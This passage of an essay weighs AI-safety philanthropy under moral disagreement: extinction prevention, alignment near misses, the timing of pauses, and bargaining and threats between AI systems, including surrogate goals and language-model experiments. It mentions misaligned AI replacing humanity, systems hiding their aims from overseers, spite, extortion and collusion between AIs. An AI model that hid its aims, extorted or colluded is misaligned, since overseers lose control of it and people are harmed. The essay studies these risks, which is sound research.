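The philanthropic finding is also less precise. The Delft researchers calculated shares of variance, while Rethink Priorities changed the settings and judged how much the results moved. Rethink Priorities' *Taking Uncertainty Seriously (or, Why Tools Matter)* says that small changes in the moral weight of different species can also alter the results. It also says "we're largely guessing" about most of the important factual claims behind work on global catastrophes. If so, facts may affect the results more than values do partly because so few of the facts are known, and their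 share of the influence should shrink as researchers learn more.

### From climate to AI

Some differences between AI safety and climate policy make facts matter more to the ranking, and others make values matter more. Climate researchers share growth scenarios and a physical model that reproduces past temperatures. They can narrow 1.5 million versions of that model to 1,001 by checking them against past climate data. AI researchers have no agreed model of how a given project changes the chance of a catastrophe, and no past AI takeovers to test one against. The plausible range for many facts is therefore very wide, which should increase the share of the variance that facts explain.

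But the range of values is wider too. All four theories in JUSTICE count the same people, because the scenarios set the population and no policy can change it. They also agree that consuming more makes people better off. The funder's friends disagree about who counts, so they can disagree about whether a project is good at all. A model in which everybody has the same basic goals can't show how often that would happen.

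Disagreement about who counts also makes facts and values harder to separate. Suppose preventing extinction scores 10 if the future will be small and 30 if it will be large, but 0 on a view that ignores future people. If all four combinations of future size and moral view are equally likely, the average score is 10 and the variance is 150. Whether future people matter accounts for 100 of that variance, and the size of the future accounts for 25. The remaining 25, a sixth of the total, comes from the interaction between the two, because the size of the future matters only if future people do. The interaction's share grows as the possible future gets larger, and would be 28% if a large future scored 90 instead of 30.

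JUSTICE also leaves out some values that matter in its own field. Many poorer countries argue that those who caused past emissions should pay for them. All four formulas depend only on how consumption is distributed, so they can't distinguish a region that grew rich by polluting from one that grew rich cleanly. The funder's lawyer would object in the same way to an AI model that recorded how many people died but not who had put them at risk or whether they had consented.

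Applying the Delft figure to AI safety would therefore be a mistake. Zatarain Salazar and colleagues say only that normative uncertainty can outweigh socioeconomic uncertainty in highly aggregated climate models. Nobody has measured either share for AI.

### What a comparable AI study would need

Researchers would first need a model that describes outcomes without assigning them value. Besides the chance of extinction, it would have to include how many people and digital minds existed, how much they suffered, who held power and what people had consented to. Otherwise the model would omit the outcomes that matter most under some moral views before anyone applied a welfare function.

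The existing proposals cover only part of this. A commenter on *Rebooting AI Governance* quotes the plans of MTAIR, a project that maps the hypotheses behind arguments about AI risk. Its members hoped to turn the map into a model that could estimate the probability of a particular catastrophe, or of a given approach preventing it. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* suggests starting with software for the parts of the problem that interest many policy groups, which is probably more realistic than modelling everything at once. But a probability of catastrophe would still leave out what the suffering-focused friend wants to know about the survivors.

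The researchers would then have to write a welfare function for each moral view, find the best policy under each, and score that policy under all the others. Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model has a suitable structure, since it estimates each fund's effects before applying any worldview. It also separates two questions about animals that people often confuse. Rethink Priorities explains that helping a chicken that has a 50% chance of feeling nothing is a gamble, unlike helping one that certainly feels half as much as a human. A study of AI would need the same distinction for computer programs. Whether a program feels anything is at least partly a factual question, while how much its feelings matter is a moral one.

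Some inputs would fit neither category. The scepticism about the best outcomes that ruined the AI fund's score in the Donor Compass might reflect distrust of the forecasts or a dislike of long shots. A study could change its conclusion just by labelling that scepticism a fact instead of a value, or the reverse. The researchers would do better to report attitudes to risk separately, along with disagreements about who counts, how much suffering matters and which trade-offs are acceptable.

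They would also have to justify the range of every input, then repeat the analysis with wider and narrower ranges. Since the funder has to choose between projects, they should report how often each input changes which project comes first, as well as that input's share of the variance.

Until somebody does this, she can ask each friend to rank the projects twice, under two forecasts that differ on a single disputed fact. If the friends' rankings converge under one forecast, research on that fact is worth paying for. If they still differ under both, she can skip that research and start bargaining.

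## Preventing extinction, aligning AI and slowing down

In the funder's table, extinction prevention scored −60 on the suffering-focused view and alignment scored 40. She made up the numbers, but their signs reflect real arguments about what would happen if humanity survived or if an AI replaced it. Similar arguments apply to slowing AI development, which she hasn't scored yet.

### Preventing extinction

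The simplest case for preventing extinction is about people who are already alive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, based on the world population when it was written. Even someone who sees no value in creating happy people would consider that a vast harm.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, work out how much spending this justifies in the United States. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an AI disaster, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more, or 1.85% per decade. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years,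 roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley expect a package of precautions to cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume it would cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years' discounting at 7%. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive now, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even if nobody counts foreigners or future generations. With the less cautious figures that they think more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

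The cut of 0.1 points is a judgement about the whole package, most of which would go on defences against pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. But at the same cautious values, spending $10 billion on AI work would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a global catastrophe by only about one in 65,000. The funder's doctor friend could accept that without caring about the far future.

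Her upside-focused friend would want to spend far more. Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots" as a guide for governments. It would support cutting pensions and medical care to pay researchers large salaries not to develop slightly risky technologies, or to build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Voters would vote out any government that tried it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by almost as much. The main projects it would leave out are those, such as refuges, that do little for people alive today. A private funder who thinks those projects do good can pay for them without needing voters' support.

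### Who would settle space instead?

Whether they do good depends on what the survivors' descendants would make of the future. Let V be the expected value, on some moral view, of the future if humanity survives. Let q be the chance that somebody else would fill the gap if it didn't, and U the value of the future they would create. Leaving aside the deaths of people alive now, lowering the chance of extinction by d changes expected value by

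d × (V − qU).

If nobody would take humanity's place, the second term is zero, so only the sign of V matters. The upside-focused friend thinks V is enormous, while the suffering-focused friend may think it is negative.

Lukas Gloor concludes that, for people mainly concerned with preventing suffering, reducing extinction risk is unpromising and possibly harmful. As far as anyone knows, all the suffering in the observable universe is on Earth. Settling space could multiply it through indifference, cruelty or competition, even if most settlers were happy. Surviving humans might also rescue beings suffering elsewhere, but the universe looks empty, so Gloor expects few such rescues. Someone with his concerns therefore has more to lose than to gain from space settlement.

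This doesn't require believing that most futures are hellish. Gloor thinks extremely good outcomes are much likelier than extremely bad ones, because people would aim for the good ones. He also thinks that only people who give suffering far more weight than happiness will end up with different priorities. He guesses, very roughly, that they would have to count extreme suffering about 100 times as heavily as extreme happiness. Someone who counted it ten times as heavily might sound suffering-focused but still want to fund the same projects as someone who is upside-focused.

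Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, reach the opposite conclusion. They agree that most of what is at stake lies in futures where humanity's descendants settle space, and that the lives of today's humans and animals are a poor guide to those futures. They think it is more useful to ask what future people will want. If those people care about others even a little, and have far more power than people today to act on that concern, they should do more good than harm.

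They also consider who might replace humans. Another intelligent species could evolve on Earth, or aliens could settle the same region of space, and either might have worse values than ours. Suppose the suffering-focused friend scores a human future at −10 and the alternative at −30. If the alternative has a 20% chance of happening, V − qU is −10 + 6 = −4, and preventing extinction does harm. If the chance is 50%, V − qU is −10 + 15 = 5, and preventing extinction does good, even though she expects humans to make the universe worse. With these scores, preventing extinction does good whenever q is above one-third.

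After most catastrophes, our most likely successors are other humans. Gloor puts the chance that a huge pandemic or nuclear war would only delay space settlement at 80% or more, because survivors would probably rebuild. If q is 85%, preventing the catastrophe is good on the suffering-focused view if the rebuilt civilisation would cause at least 18% more suffering than ours. Gloor thinks the new civilisation would probably be worse, since it might have harsher values or a more dangerous balance of power, but he tentatively doubts that the difference is large enough. Nobody can predict a future civilisation's values precisely enough to settle whether it would cross that 18% threshold, so the funder's −60 was much too confident for work on pandemics and nuclear war.

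Another defence of survival is that it keeps options open. If the future looks bad, our descendants can decide not to settle space, whereas extinction is final. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider this argument weak. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* explains that people wise enough to stop would probably have created a good future anyway, while people on course to create astronomical suffering are the least likely to notice and turn back. The essay argues for spending some of the money on making the future better if humanity survives, not for letting humanity die out.

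Risk aversion can also turn the value of preventing extinction from positive to negative. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that efforts to secure a long, happy future also raise the chance of a long, miserable one. Suppose extinction is worth zero, and survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100. Survival is then worth 20 on average, so it beats extinction. One standard way to represent caution is to square the chance of the better outcome, which cuts its weight from 60% to 36% and raises the worse outcome's weight to 64%. Survival then scores −28. The funder could reach that result while agreeing with the upside-focused friend about every fact and how good each future would be.

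Gloor advises suffering-focused people not to increase the risk of extinction, because most people badly want humanity to continue and he regards respecting other people's aims as part of morality. He suggests that those who reduce extinction risk should also fund some work to reduce s-risks, an arrangement similar to the bargains the funder has already considered.

### Raising the value of survival

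The funder can also try to raise V. MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays argue that this may matter more than raising the chance of survival. The round figures used earlier give humanity an 80% chance of surviving to a future worth 10% of the best one. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1% of the best future's value, while raising V by one point adds 0.8%. Funding survival is therefore better only if a dollar raises the chance of survival by more than eight times as many points as it would raise V.

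The figure of 10% seems low for a future without any obvious disaster. One argument for it is that a rich, free and peaceful civilisation could still lose most of what it might have achieved through a single mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. If value depends on eight factors multiplied together, a future that scores 75% on each is worth only 0.75⁸, or about 10%, of the best possible future. If the factors were added instead, the same future would be worth 75%, and an extra point of survival would be worth almost as much as an extra point of quality. The strength of MacAskill's case for quality therefore depends on the contestable claim that the factors multiply.

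Making the future better has one advantage over ensuring survival when moral views conflict. Raising V is good by a view's own standards whether V is positive or negative, so there is no threshold at which success becomes harmful. But people disagree about what would raise V. Gloor imagines that 10% of futures continue much like the present and another 10% contain astronomical suffering. Turning the first group into paradise would prevent far less suffering than reducing the probability of the second by one percentage point. An upside-focused person would prefer the paradise, particularly if it were large.

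In March 2025 MacAskill took part in an online debate on this choice. The announcement, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), included a sample question about whether any way of improving the future has moral support as broad as preventing extinction does. Stopping future torture might have broader support, because almost nobody would object to removing torture from an otherwise splendid future, whereas some of the funder's friends have doubts about whether survival is good.

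Those doubts disappear if the friend comes to believe that whoever replaced us would do worse. But even the upside-focused friend should turn against extinction prevention if she decides that human descendants would do worse than their replacements, or would make the future worse than an empty one.

### Aligning AI

If an AI killed everyone, the AI would still exist, so q would be close to 1. Preventing that kind of extinction is good for the long-term future if humans would do better than the AI, and bad if they would do worse. This is why Gloor separates AI from pandemics and nuclear war. A misaligned AI would probably settle space itself, so it wouldn't prevent the space settlement that the suffering-focused friend wants to avoid.

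An AI could cause suffering in pursuit of its goals without being cruel. It might build vast numbers of smaller programs to run its factories or do its research, and some of them might be able to suffer. It might simulate the history of evolution in enough detail that the simulated animals felt pain. Conflict with other AI systems could also cause suffering. An AI indifferent to suffering would accept any amount of it for a slight gain in efficiency, while one that shared ordinary human compassion would use fewer or cruder simulations, even if that were slightly less efficient. Gloor thinks even a 5% credence in digital suffering makes this important, given how many such programs there could be.

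That gives the suffering-focused friend a reason to support alignment that is unrelated to saving humanity. The doctor supports it because it protects his patients and might bring them cures, and the upside-focused friend supports it because she wants people to shape the future. Few other projects on the funder's list appeal to all three for such different reasons.

### Near misses

The friend's main reservation is about near misses, in which an AI almost shares human values but the remaining error has terrible results. An AI whose goal is to create as many happy minds as possible, but which misunderstands happiness, might create trillions of miserable ones, whereas an AI whose goal is to cover the planet in solar panels has no particular reason to create minds. An AI could also do harm by faithfully serving its makers, for example if they hate some group of outsiders or grant every citizen,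 including sadists, a share of the galaxy. And people might fix a definition of suffering in an AI's goals before they have recognized every kind of mind that can suffer.

How much this matters depends on how common near misses are and how bad. Suppose that on the suffering-focused view a future run by an AI with arbitrary goals scores −10, and one run by a well-aligned AI scores −1. Alignment research replaces the first with the second, except that a fraction e of its attempts end in a near miss that scores −M. It does good on average if

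(1 − e) + eM < 10.

If one attempt in ten ends in a near miss, the research is worthwhile only if M is below 91, meaning that a near miss is no more than about nine times as bad as ordinary misalignment. If one attempt in a hundred ends in a near miss, the limit rises to about 90 times as bad. Gloor expects most failures to cause no more suffering than an AI with arbitrary goals would. But nobody has good evidence about the worst failures, and a few futures designed around minds could easily be 90 times as bad as one that contains minds only by accident.

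The funder can reduce this risk by choosing among alignment projects. Gloor favours research on systems that let people correct them or switch them off, because that gives people more time to notice a mistake. He also suggests first building AI with limited aims that helps keep the world stable, and waiting before trying to write all of human morality into a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose priorities are very different, has also warned against trying to fully specify human values in early designs. Gloor concludes that, for suffering-focused people, alignment work is neutral or slightly good if researchers ignore the worst failures, and very good if they take care to avoid them. The funder's score of 40 is a fair average of these two cases, but individual grants can score higher or lower.

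### Aligned with whom?

People who give great weight to animals or digital minds have a different worry, which remains even if alignment succeeds completely. Most humans eat animals from factory farms. An AI that did what most humans wanted might spread those farms, or recreate wild nature, including its hunger and disease, on other planets because people find it beautiful. It might also fill computer games with characters who really suffer. An AI with arbitrary goals would be just as indifferent to these victims, but it would have no reason to create wildlife or game characters.

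A hopeful reply is that an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would solve this problem. It could explain what animals feel and invent meat substitutes that everyone preferred. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses a general version of this reply as a sceptical objection to its own case for preparing early. On this view, people need to work only on alignment now, because a catastrophically misaligned superintelligence would make preparations for other problems useless, and an aligned one could solve those problems for us.

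The reply is persuasive about problems that people want to solve and can't, but factory farming isn't obviously one of them. Many people already know roughly how it treats animals and still buy the meat, so better advice might change little. An obedient AI would help only if somebody asked it to. The funder could support alignment research that leaves room for people's values to improve, or give separately to work on animals and AI welfare.

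On this view, the value of alignment depends critically on how humans in control would treat the beings they neglect. If concern for those beings keeps spreading, as it has for some groups of people in the past, alignment is good here too. But successful alignment does harm if humans would deliberately create more victims than an indifferent machine would create by accident.

### Slowing down

Delay looks like a very small loss to anyone who cares mainly about the long-term future. If civilisation could last a billion years, starting ten years late would lose only a hundred-millionth of it, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would justify the wait. Bostrom made the classic version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he estimated that a future in space could hold far more than 10²³ human lives.

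*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* replies that this reasoning applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid would leave a dead planet, while AI systems that destroyed humanity could build a civilisation of their own. That would be a "catastrophe of replacement", and its clearest victims would be the eight billion people alive today, who also stand to gain most from faster medical progress. On this view, a one-year delay is acceptable if it cuts the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that cuts it by one point is not, because nearly a billion people would die during the longer delay.

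The figure of nearly a billion is too high. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years, and AI could not save all of them. But cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save only 80 million of eight billion people on average, so the conclusion stands. By this count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 points, even on the generous assumption that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived.

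Bostrom (2026) develops this kind of comparison in his paper on the timing of superintelligence. In the version with safety progress, people die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40 before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. Safety work shrinks the risk that the launch kills everyone at a continuous rate r, which is about 0.22 if the risk falls by 20% a year. His formula for the best launch date amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

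(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

One can adapt the rule for the upside-focused friend by replacing m₀ with the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation, say 0.1%, and setting m₁ to zero, assuming a safe superintelligence would end such dangers. The table shows how long each friend would wait if launching today carried a 50% risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Present-people wait | Risk at launch | Upside-focused wait | Risk at launch |
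|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 170 years | 9% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 64 years | 2% |
| 20% | 7 years | 10% | 21 years | 0.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 3.1 years | 0.04% |

On the present-people view, the wait should be longest when safety work progresses at a middling rate. If progress is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, people would die of old age for almost no improvement in safety. In three of the four rows, both friends want to wait, so they could support the same pause now and argue later about when to end it. But if the initial risk were 5% and fell by 20% a year, the doctor would want to launch at once and the upside-focused friend would want to wait 11 years. They would then disagree about whether even a short delay is good or bad.

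The idea of replacement matters less than it first appears. If a civilisation of AI systems were worth 90% as much as a human one, the upside-focused friend in the third row would wait about 11 years instead of 21. She would give up on delay only if the AI civilisation were worth more than 99% as much as ours, which some people believe but is a bold claim about minds that don't exist yet.

### Complications in Bostrom's model

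Bostrom tests many variations. Discounting future years of life favours a longer wait, because it reduces the value of a very long life. With a 3% discount rate, the present-people wait in the second row rises from 9 years to 15. Assuming that life after the launch is much better than life before it shortens the wait, but only up to a point. Giving priority to the worst-off also favours an earlier launch, in his view, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He considers the objection that nobody gains much from living past about seventy, which would favour a longer delay, and replies that this impression reflects the illness and loneliness of old age today.

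He also argues that the timing of a pause matters. Researchers could learn much more from a finished system than from its predecessors, so safety should improve fastest in the first weeks and months after it exists. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice fits the present-people view well. An upside-focused person would agree about the late pause but has much less reason to hurry towards it, and hurrying could leave less time for other precautions to develop.

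### Objections to the present-people case

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds the paper alarming. He argues that it counts how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what they want, and many want humanity to continue after them. He expects that an ordinary person would think it crazy to accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

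Readers of the online version of Bostrom's paper argued about the same point. One said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and many of us might never have been born. Another doubted that people care so much about posterity, citing falling birth rates, weak action on climate change and a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad. Someone answered that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead. Both sides have a point, since people can care about humanity's future and still care more about their own parents. But very few people give future generations no weight at all, as the model does.

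A further problem is that, as Bostrom notes, the risk in his simplest model could be either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of people who die. The model therefore treats a 90% chance of extinction as equal to a plan that is certain to kill 90% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would call that plan monstrous, and the gamble is arguably worse because it will probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom has replied that the model compares life expectancies and doesn't show that such risks are acceptable. That describes the model fairly, but it also means that a high life expectancy can't justify a launch by itself.

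For the lawyer, consent matters more than any of these numbers. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* also appeals to rights, but against a slowdown, because enforcing one means coercing people who want to innovate. It favours a presumption of liberty. But most defenders of liberty allow the state to stop one person from endangering another, so this presumption is weak if the danger is real. It is stronger against a slowdown that depends on mass surveillance or never ends.

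### Would delay reduce the risk?

All these calculations assume that the risk falls during a delay, which the same essay questions. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and the essay argues that AI is likely to follow the same pattern. It also finds no evidence that the good behaviour of current systems is faked. Haggstrom, by contrast, cites growing evidence, some of it from the AI company Anthropic, that AI systems are becoming aware of their own situation, which could help a misaligned system hide its aims. The comparison with aeroplanes is reasonable for ordinary faults, but it fails for the kind that a delay is meant to prevent, which nobody would survive to fix.

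A pause also requires countries to cooperate, or at least to see some advantage in it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states that each decide whether to pause. Pausing is a state's best choice on purely selfish grounds if the risk of catastrophe is above that state's threshold, which depends on the capability gap between the two. The paper uses a risk of 15%, which includes permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. In the surveys it cites, between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance of such disasters at 10% or more. If the model is right, a moratorium doesn't require governments to share a moral view, but they would have to agree roughly about the risk, because a government that underestimated it would keep racing.

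Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to secret military projects or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, making progress sudden and dangerous when the pause ended. A pause that came too early could discredit a later one, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He is least worried about a leading developer using its head start to pause, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks current leads are only a few months. Two countries could also agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

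So a grant for "slowing down" could be good or bad on every view, depending on what it paid for. Gloor thinks that preventing a careless race would be good for people of all moral views, and a short, verified pause at a late stage comes closest to doing that. The doctor would still oppose the pause if the risk were already low, or were falling too slowly to justify the deaths in the meantime. If the pause mainly shifted the work to less careful developers, the risk would rise during the delay, and the upside-focused and suffering-focused friends should oppose it too.

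## Reducing conflict between AI systems

When a pause ends, several companies and governments may each have powerful AI systems with different goals. If those systems fight, almost everyone loses by their own standards. A war would use up resources that the upside-focused friend wants for a flourishing future, and it would kill the doctor's patients. The suffering-focused friend worries most about threats. To win a concession, an AI could threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds, only because its opponent cares about suffering, and carry out the threat if the opponent refuses. Friends who disagree about extinction can therefore still agree on reducing conflict, which is why it scored well on all three views in the funder's table.

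Alignment would not remove the danger of conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that AI systems that faithfully serve different people can still fight if those people's interests diverge. Alignment could even make threats more effective, because if an AI shares its owners' horror of suffering, an extortionist could pressure it by threatening to cause suffering.

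### Why capable systems might fight

War is wasteful, so there is usually some deal that both sides would have preferred. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on political scientist James Fearon's explanation of wars between states to explain why intelligent systems would fail to reach such a deal. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental tasks.)

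Private information is one cause of conflict. Suppose systems A and B dispute a resource worth 100 points, and a war would cost each of them 20. Only B knows whether it is strong, with a 60% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. A strong B could expect 40 points from fighting, so it would refuse any lower offer, while a weak B could expect nothing and would accept almost anything. If A offers 40, it keeps 60 for certain. If it offers next to nothing, it keeps nearly 100 when B is weak, but gets only 20 on average when B is strong and fights. The low offer is better for A whenever B is more likely to be weak than strong, so a rational A could still end up at war nearly half the time.

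B could prevent this war by proving its strength. But a weak B would pretend to be strong, so A needs proof, and the proof might reveal something A could use against B, such as how B's weapons work. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study systems that disclose information only on certain conditions. For example, each system could make a copy of itself and let the copies inspect each other, then report back only what the two sides needed to reach a settlement. Each side would need a way to tell whether the other's copy was genuine.

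Even systems that know everything about each other may fight if they can't make binding promises. Suppose A and B both want a resource worth 100 points. They are equally strong today, but B will be certain to win a war next year. A can expect 30 points from attacking now. If it waits, B will accept no less than 80, which leaves A with 20 at most. Both would prefer a permanent equal split to a war now, but A attacks because nothing would hold B to that agreement once B was stronger. A similar problem arises when the prize can't be divided, like a holy site. Two countries could toss a coin for it, but the loser would have no reason to give way unless something bound it to accept the result.

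The ability to make binding commitments can itself lead to conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that each build a successor committed to demanding 60% of a resource. If each system acts before it can see the other's choice, the demands clash and neither successor can back down. The systems could have promised to give way after a clash, but a rival that knew this would have demanded more.

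Some AI systems might not be averse to conflict. If developers keep whichever system scores highest relative to its rivals, a system can gain 2 points on a rival by giving up 1 point to make the rival lose 3. Enough training of this kind could make systems spiteful without anyone intending it.

Clifton doubts that greater intelligence will always solve these problems. AI systems may be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect one another, and in a race they may not be able to spare the time to make themselves transparent. Some may be so complex that nobody can tell how hard they would fight without running computationally intensive simulations. Partial progress could also make things worse, because an AI whose threats are more credible has more reason to make them.

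### When research would help

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out a research programme for avoiding such conflicts through technical work and governance. It draws on fields including international relations, behavioural economics and machine learning. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published it, now has a narrower focus. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists two streams of research, experiments on the "personas" of AI models and conceptual work on bargaining.

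Technical work on conflict is worth funding separately only if it achieves something that ordinary alignment research would not. Clifton gives two conditions for this. First, AI systems would sometimes fight if nobody intervened, either because they couldn't avoid it or because they didn't mind the damage. Second, alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for preventing the fight. It is insufficient if an aligned AI could still start a war that its owners would reject on reflection, perhaps because it committed itself before consulting them. It is unnecessary if developers can make even a misaligned AI less likely to fight, for instance by not rewarding it for harming its rivals.

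Both conditions are plausible, but they leave out some important cases. If two governments want a war and their loyal AI systems fight it for them, the remedy is diplomacy. And if alignment fails badly, researchers probably can't control the details of how an AI bargains, though they might still be able to prevent a crude trait such as spite.

### Bargaining as before, with less to lose

The most developed technical proposal aims to make failed bargaining less harmful without changing the bargaining itself. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative who decides whether to demand the desert or refrain. Both representatives raise armies, because a country without one would be defenseless against the other. In the table, Aliceland's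 payoff comes first.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A treaty to share the desert would give each country a payoff of 1. But if each government expects the other to back down, each expects a payoff of 2 without a treaty, so neither will sign.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the governments agree to change their representatives' instructions instead. Neither representative may raise an army, so a country that demands the desert can only send its leader there. Each representative must also treat a clash between the leaders as being as bad as war, perhaps because the government will cut their pay as much as it would for a war. The representatives now face the same payoff table as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, their leaders only argue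 there, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3.

A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. This one is "safe" because it does so however the representatives would have played, so nobody has to forecast the outcome or agree on what would be fair. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe their standard as no regret in the worst case, meaning that a government that accepts can never do worse than under the old instructions. The gain can still be substantial. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative makes a demand one time in four, and war breaks out in one game in 16. The new instructions would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

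A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could make his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which is just as likely to work and costs her the same amount. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. To make sure Alice chooses the harmless threat, Bob can make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against his business.

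According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea, which is modest evidence that it appeals across moral views.

Bob's plan works only if Alice believes that his agent really has the new goal, which may require her to see how it makes decisions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) proposes a method that requires only promises whose fulfilment everyone can check afterwards. Suppose, for example, that two countries dispute a seaway, which each can claim by announcement or by sending its navy. If both send navies, each gets a payoff of −10. Under the method, each country instead writes "announcement" or "navy" on a piece of paper. They reveal the papers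 together and do what they agreed in advance for that combination. If both papers say "navy", they toss a coin between war and joint control, for an average payoff of −4. The other combinations leave each country at least as well off as it would be without the agreement.

Promising to go to war on the toss of a coin is strange, and both countries would want to break the promise if they lost. But if they expected to break it, neither would be afraid to write "navy". The remaining danger of war keeps their demands in check. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), by the same researchers, shows that if outside investors can bet on the result, a safe improvement exists in almost any game where one side's gain isn't always the other's equal loss. In tests of several methods on randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made safe improvements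 considerably larger and more common.

### Higher demands

The weak point is the assumption that representatives will bargain as before when they know that failing to agree now does little harm. DiGiovanni compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

The desert game shows how much this could matter. Suppose both representatives expect the new arrangement to hold, and so make demands half the time instead of a quarter. If it holds, each country still averages 1. If it breaks down and the armies fight after all, each country averages 0, because a quarter of games now end in war. The arrangement would have to hold more than three times in four to be better than having none.

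DiGiovanni considers two ways to prevent this. An AI could make the same demands whether or not its opponent takes part in the arrangement, or it could make the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the opponent wouldn't take part. The second rule is stricter, because an AI that always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% without the hope of a safe improvement, satisfies only the first. Researchers haven't settled which rule is necessary. They also haven't fully solved the problem of how to choose between several safe improvements, and disagreement over that choice can restart the original quarrel. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) offers a partial solution for computer programs that can renegotiate after a clash, but DiGiovanni thinks some of its assumptions need more work.

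### Experiments with language models

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of interacting AI systems into three types. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, systems with partly different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In collusion, systems cooperate where people want them to compete. They also list seven risk factors: private information, network effects, selection for undesirable traits, unstable feedback, difficulty with commitment and trust, groups that develop goals or abilities their members lack, and weak security. They expect more capable AI to reduce miscoordination but warn that it could make conflict and collusion worse.

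Researchers demonstrated miscoordination with two versions of the language model GPT-3.5 that had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which they gave as pulling over to the left. Although each model did what its trainers wanted, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

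Their report also describes two 2024 studies of conflict. Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage shared fisheries, pastures and pollution, and even the best model avoided collapse only 54% of the time. Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of eight imaginary countries, and all five models they tested escalated, even though peaceful options were available. These models are now several generations old, so the studies are better evidence that such failures are possible than of how common they are today.

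Surrogate goals have had one direct test. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a place in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each version and compared how often the model gave in.

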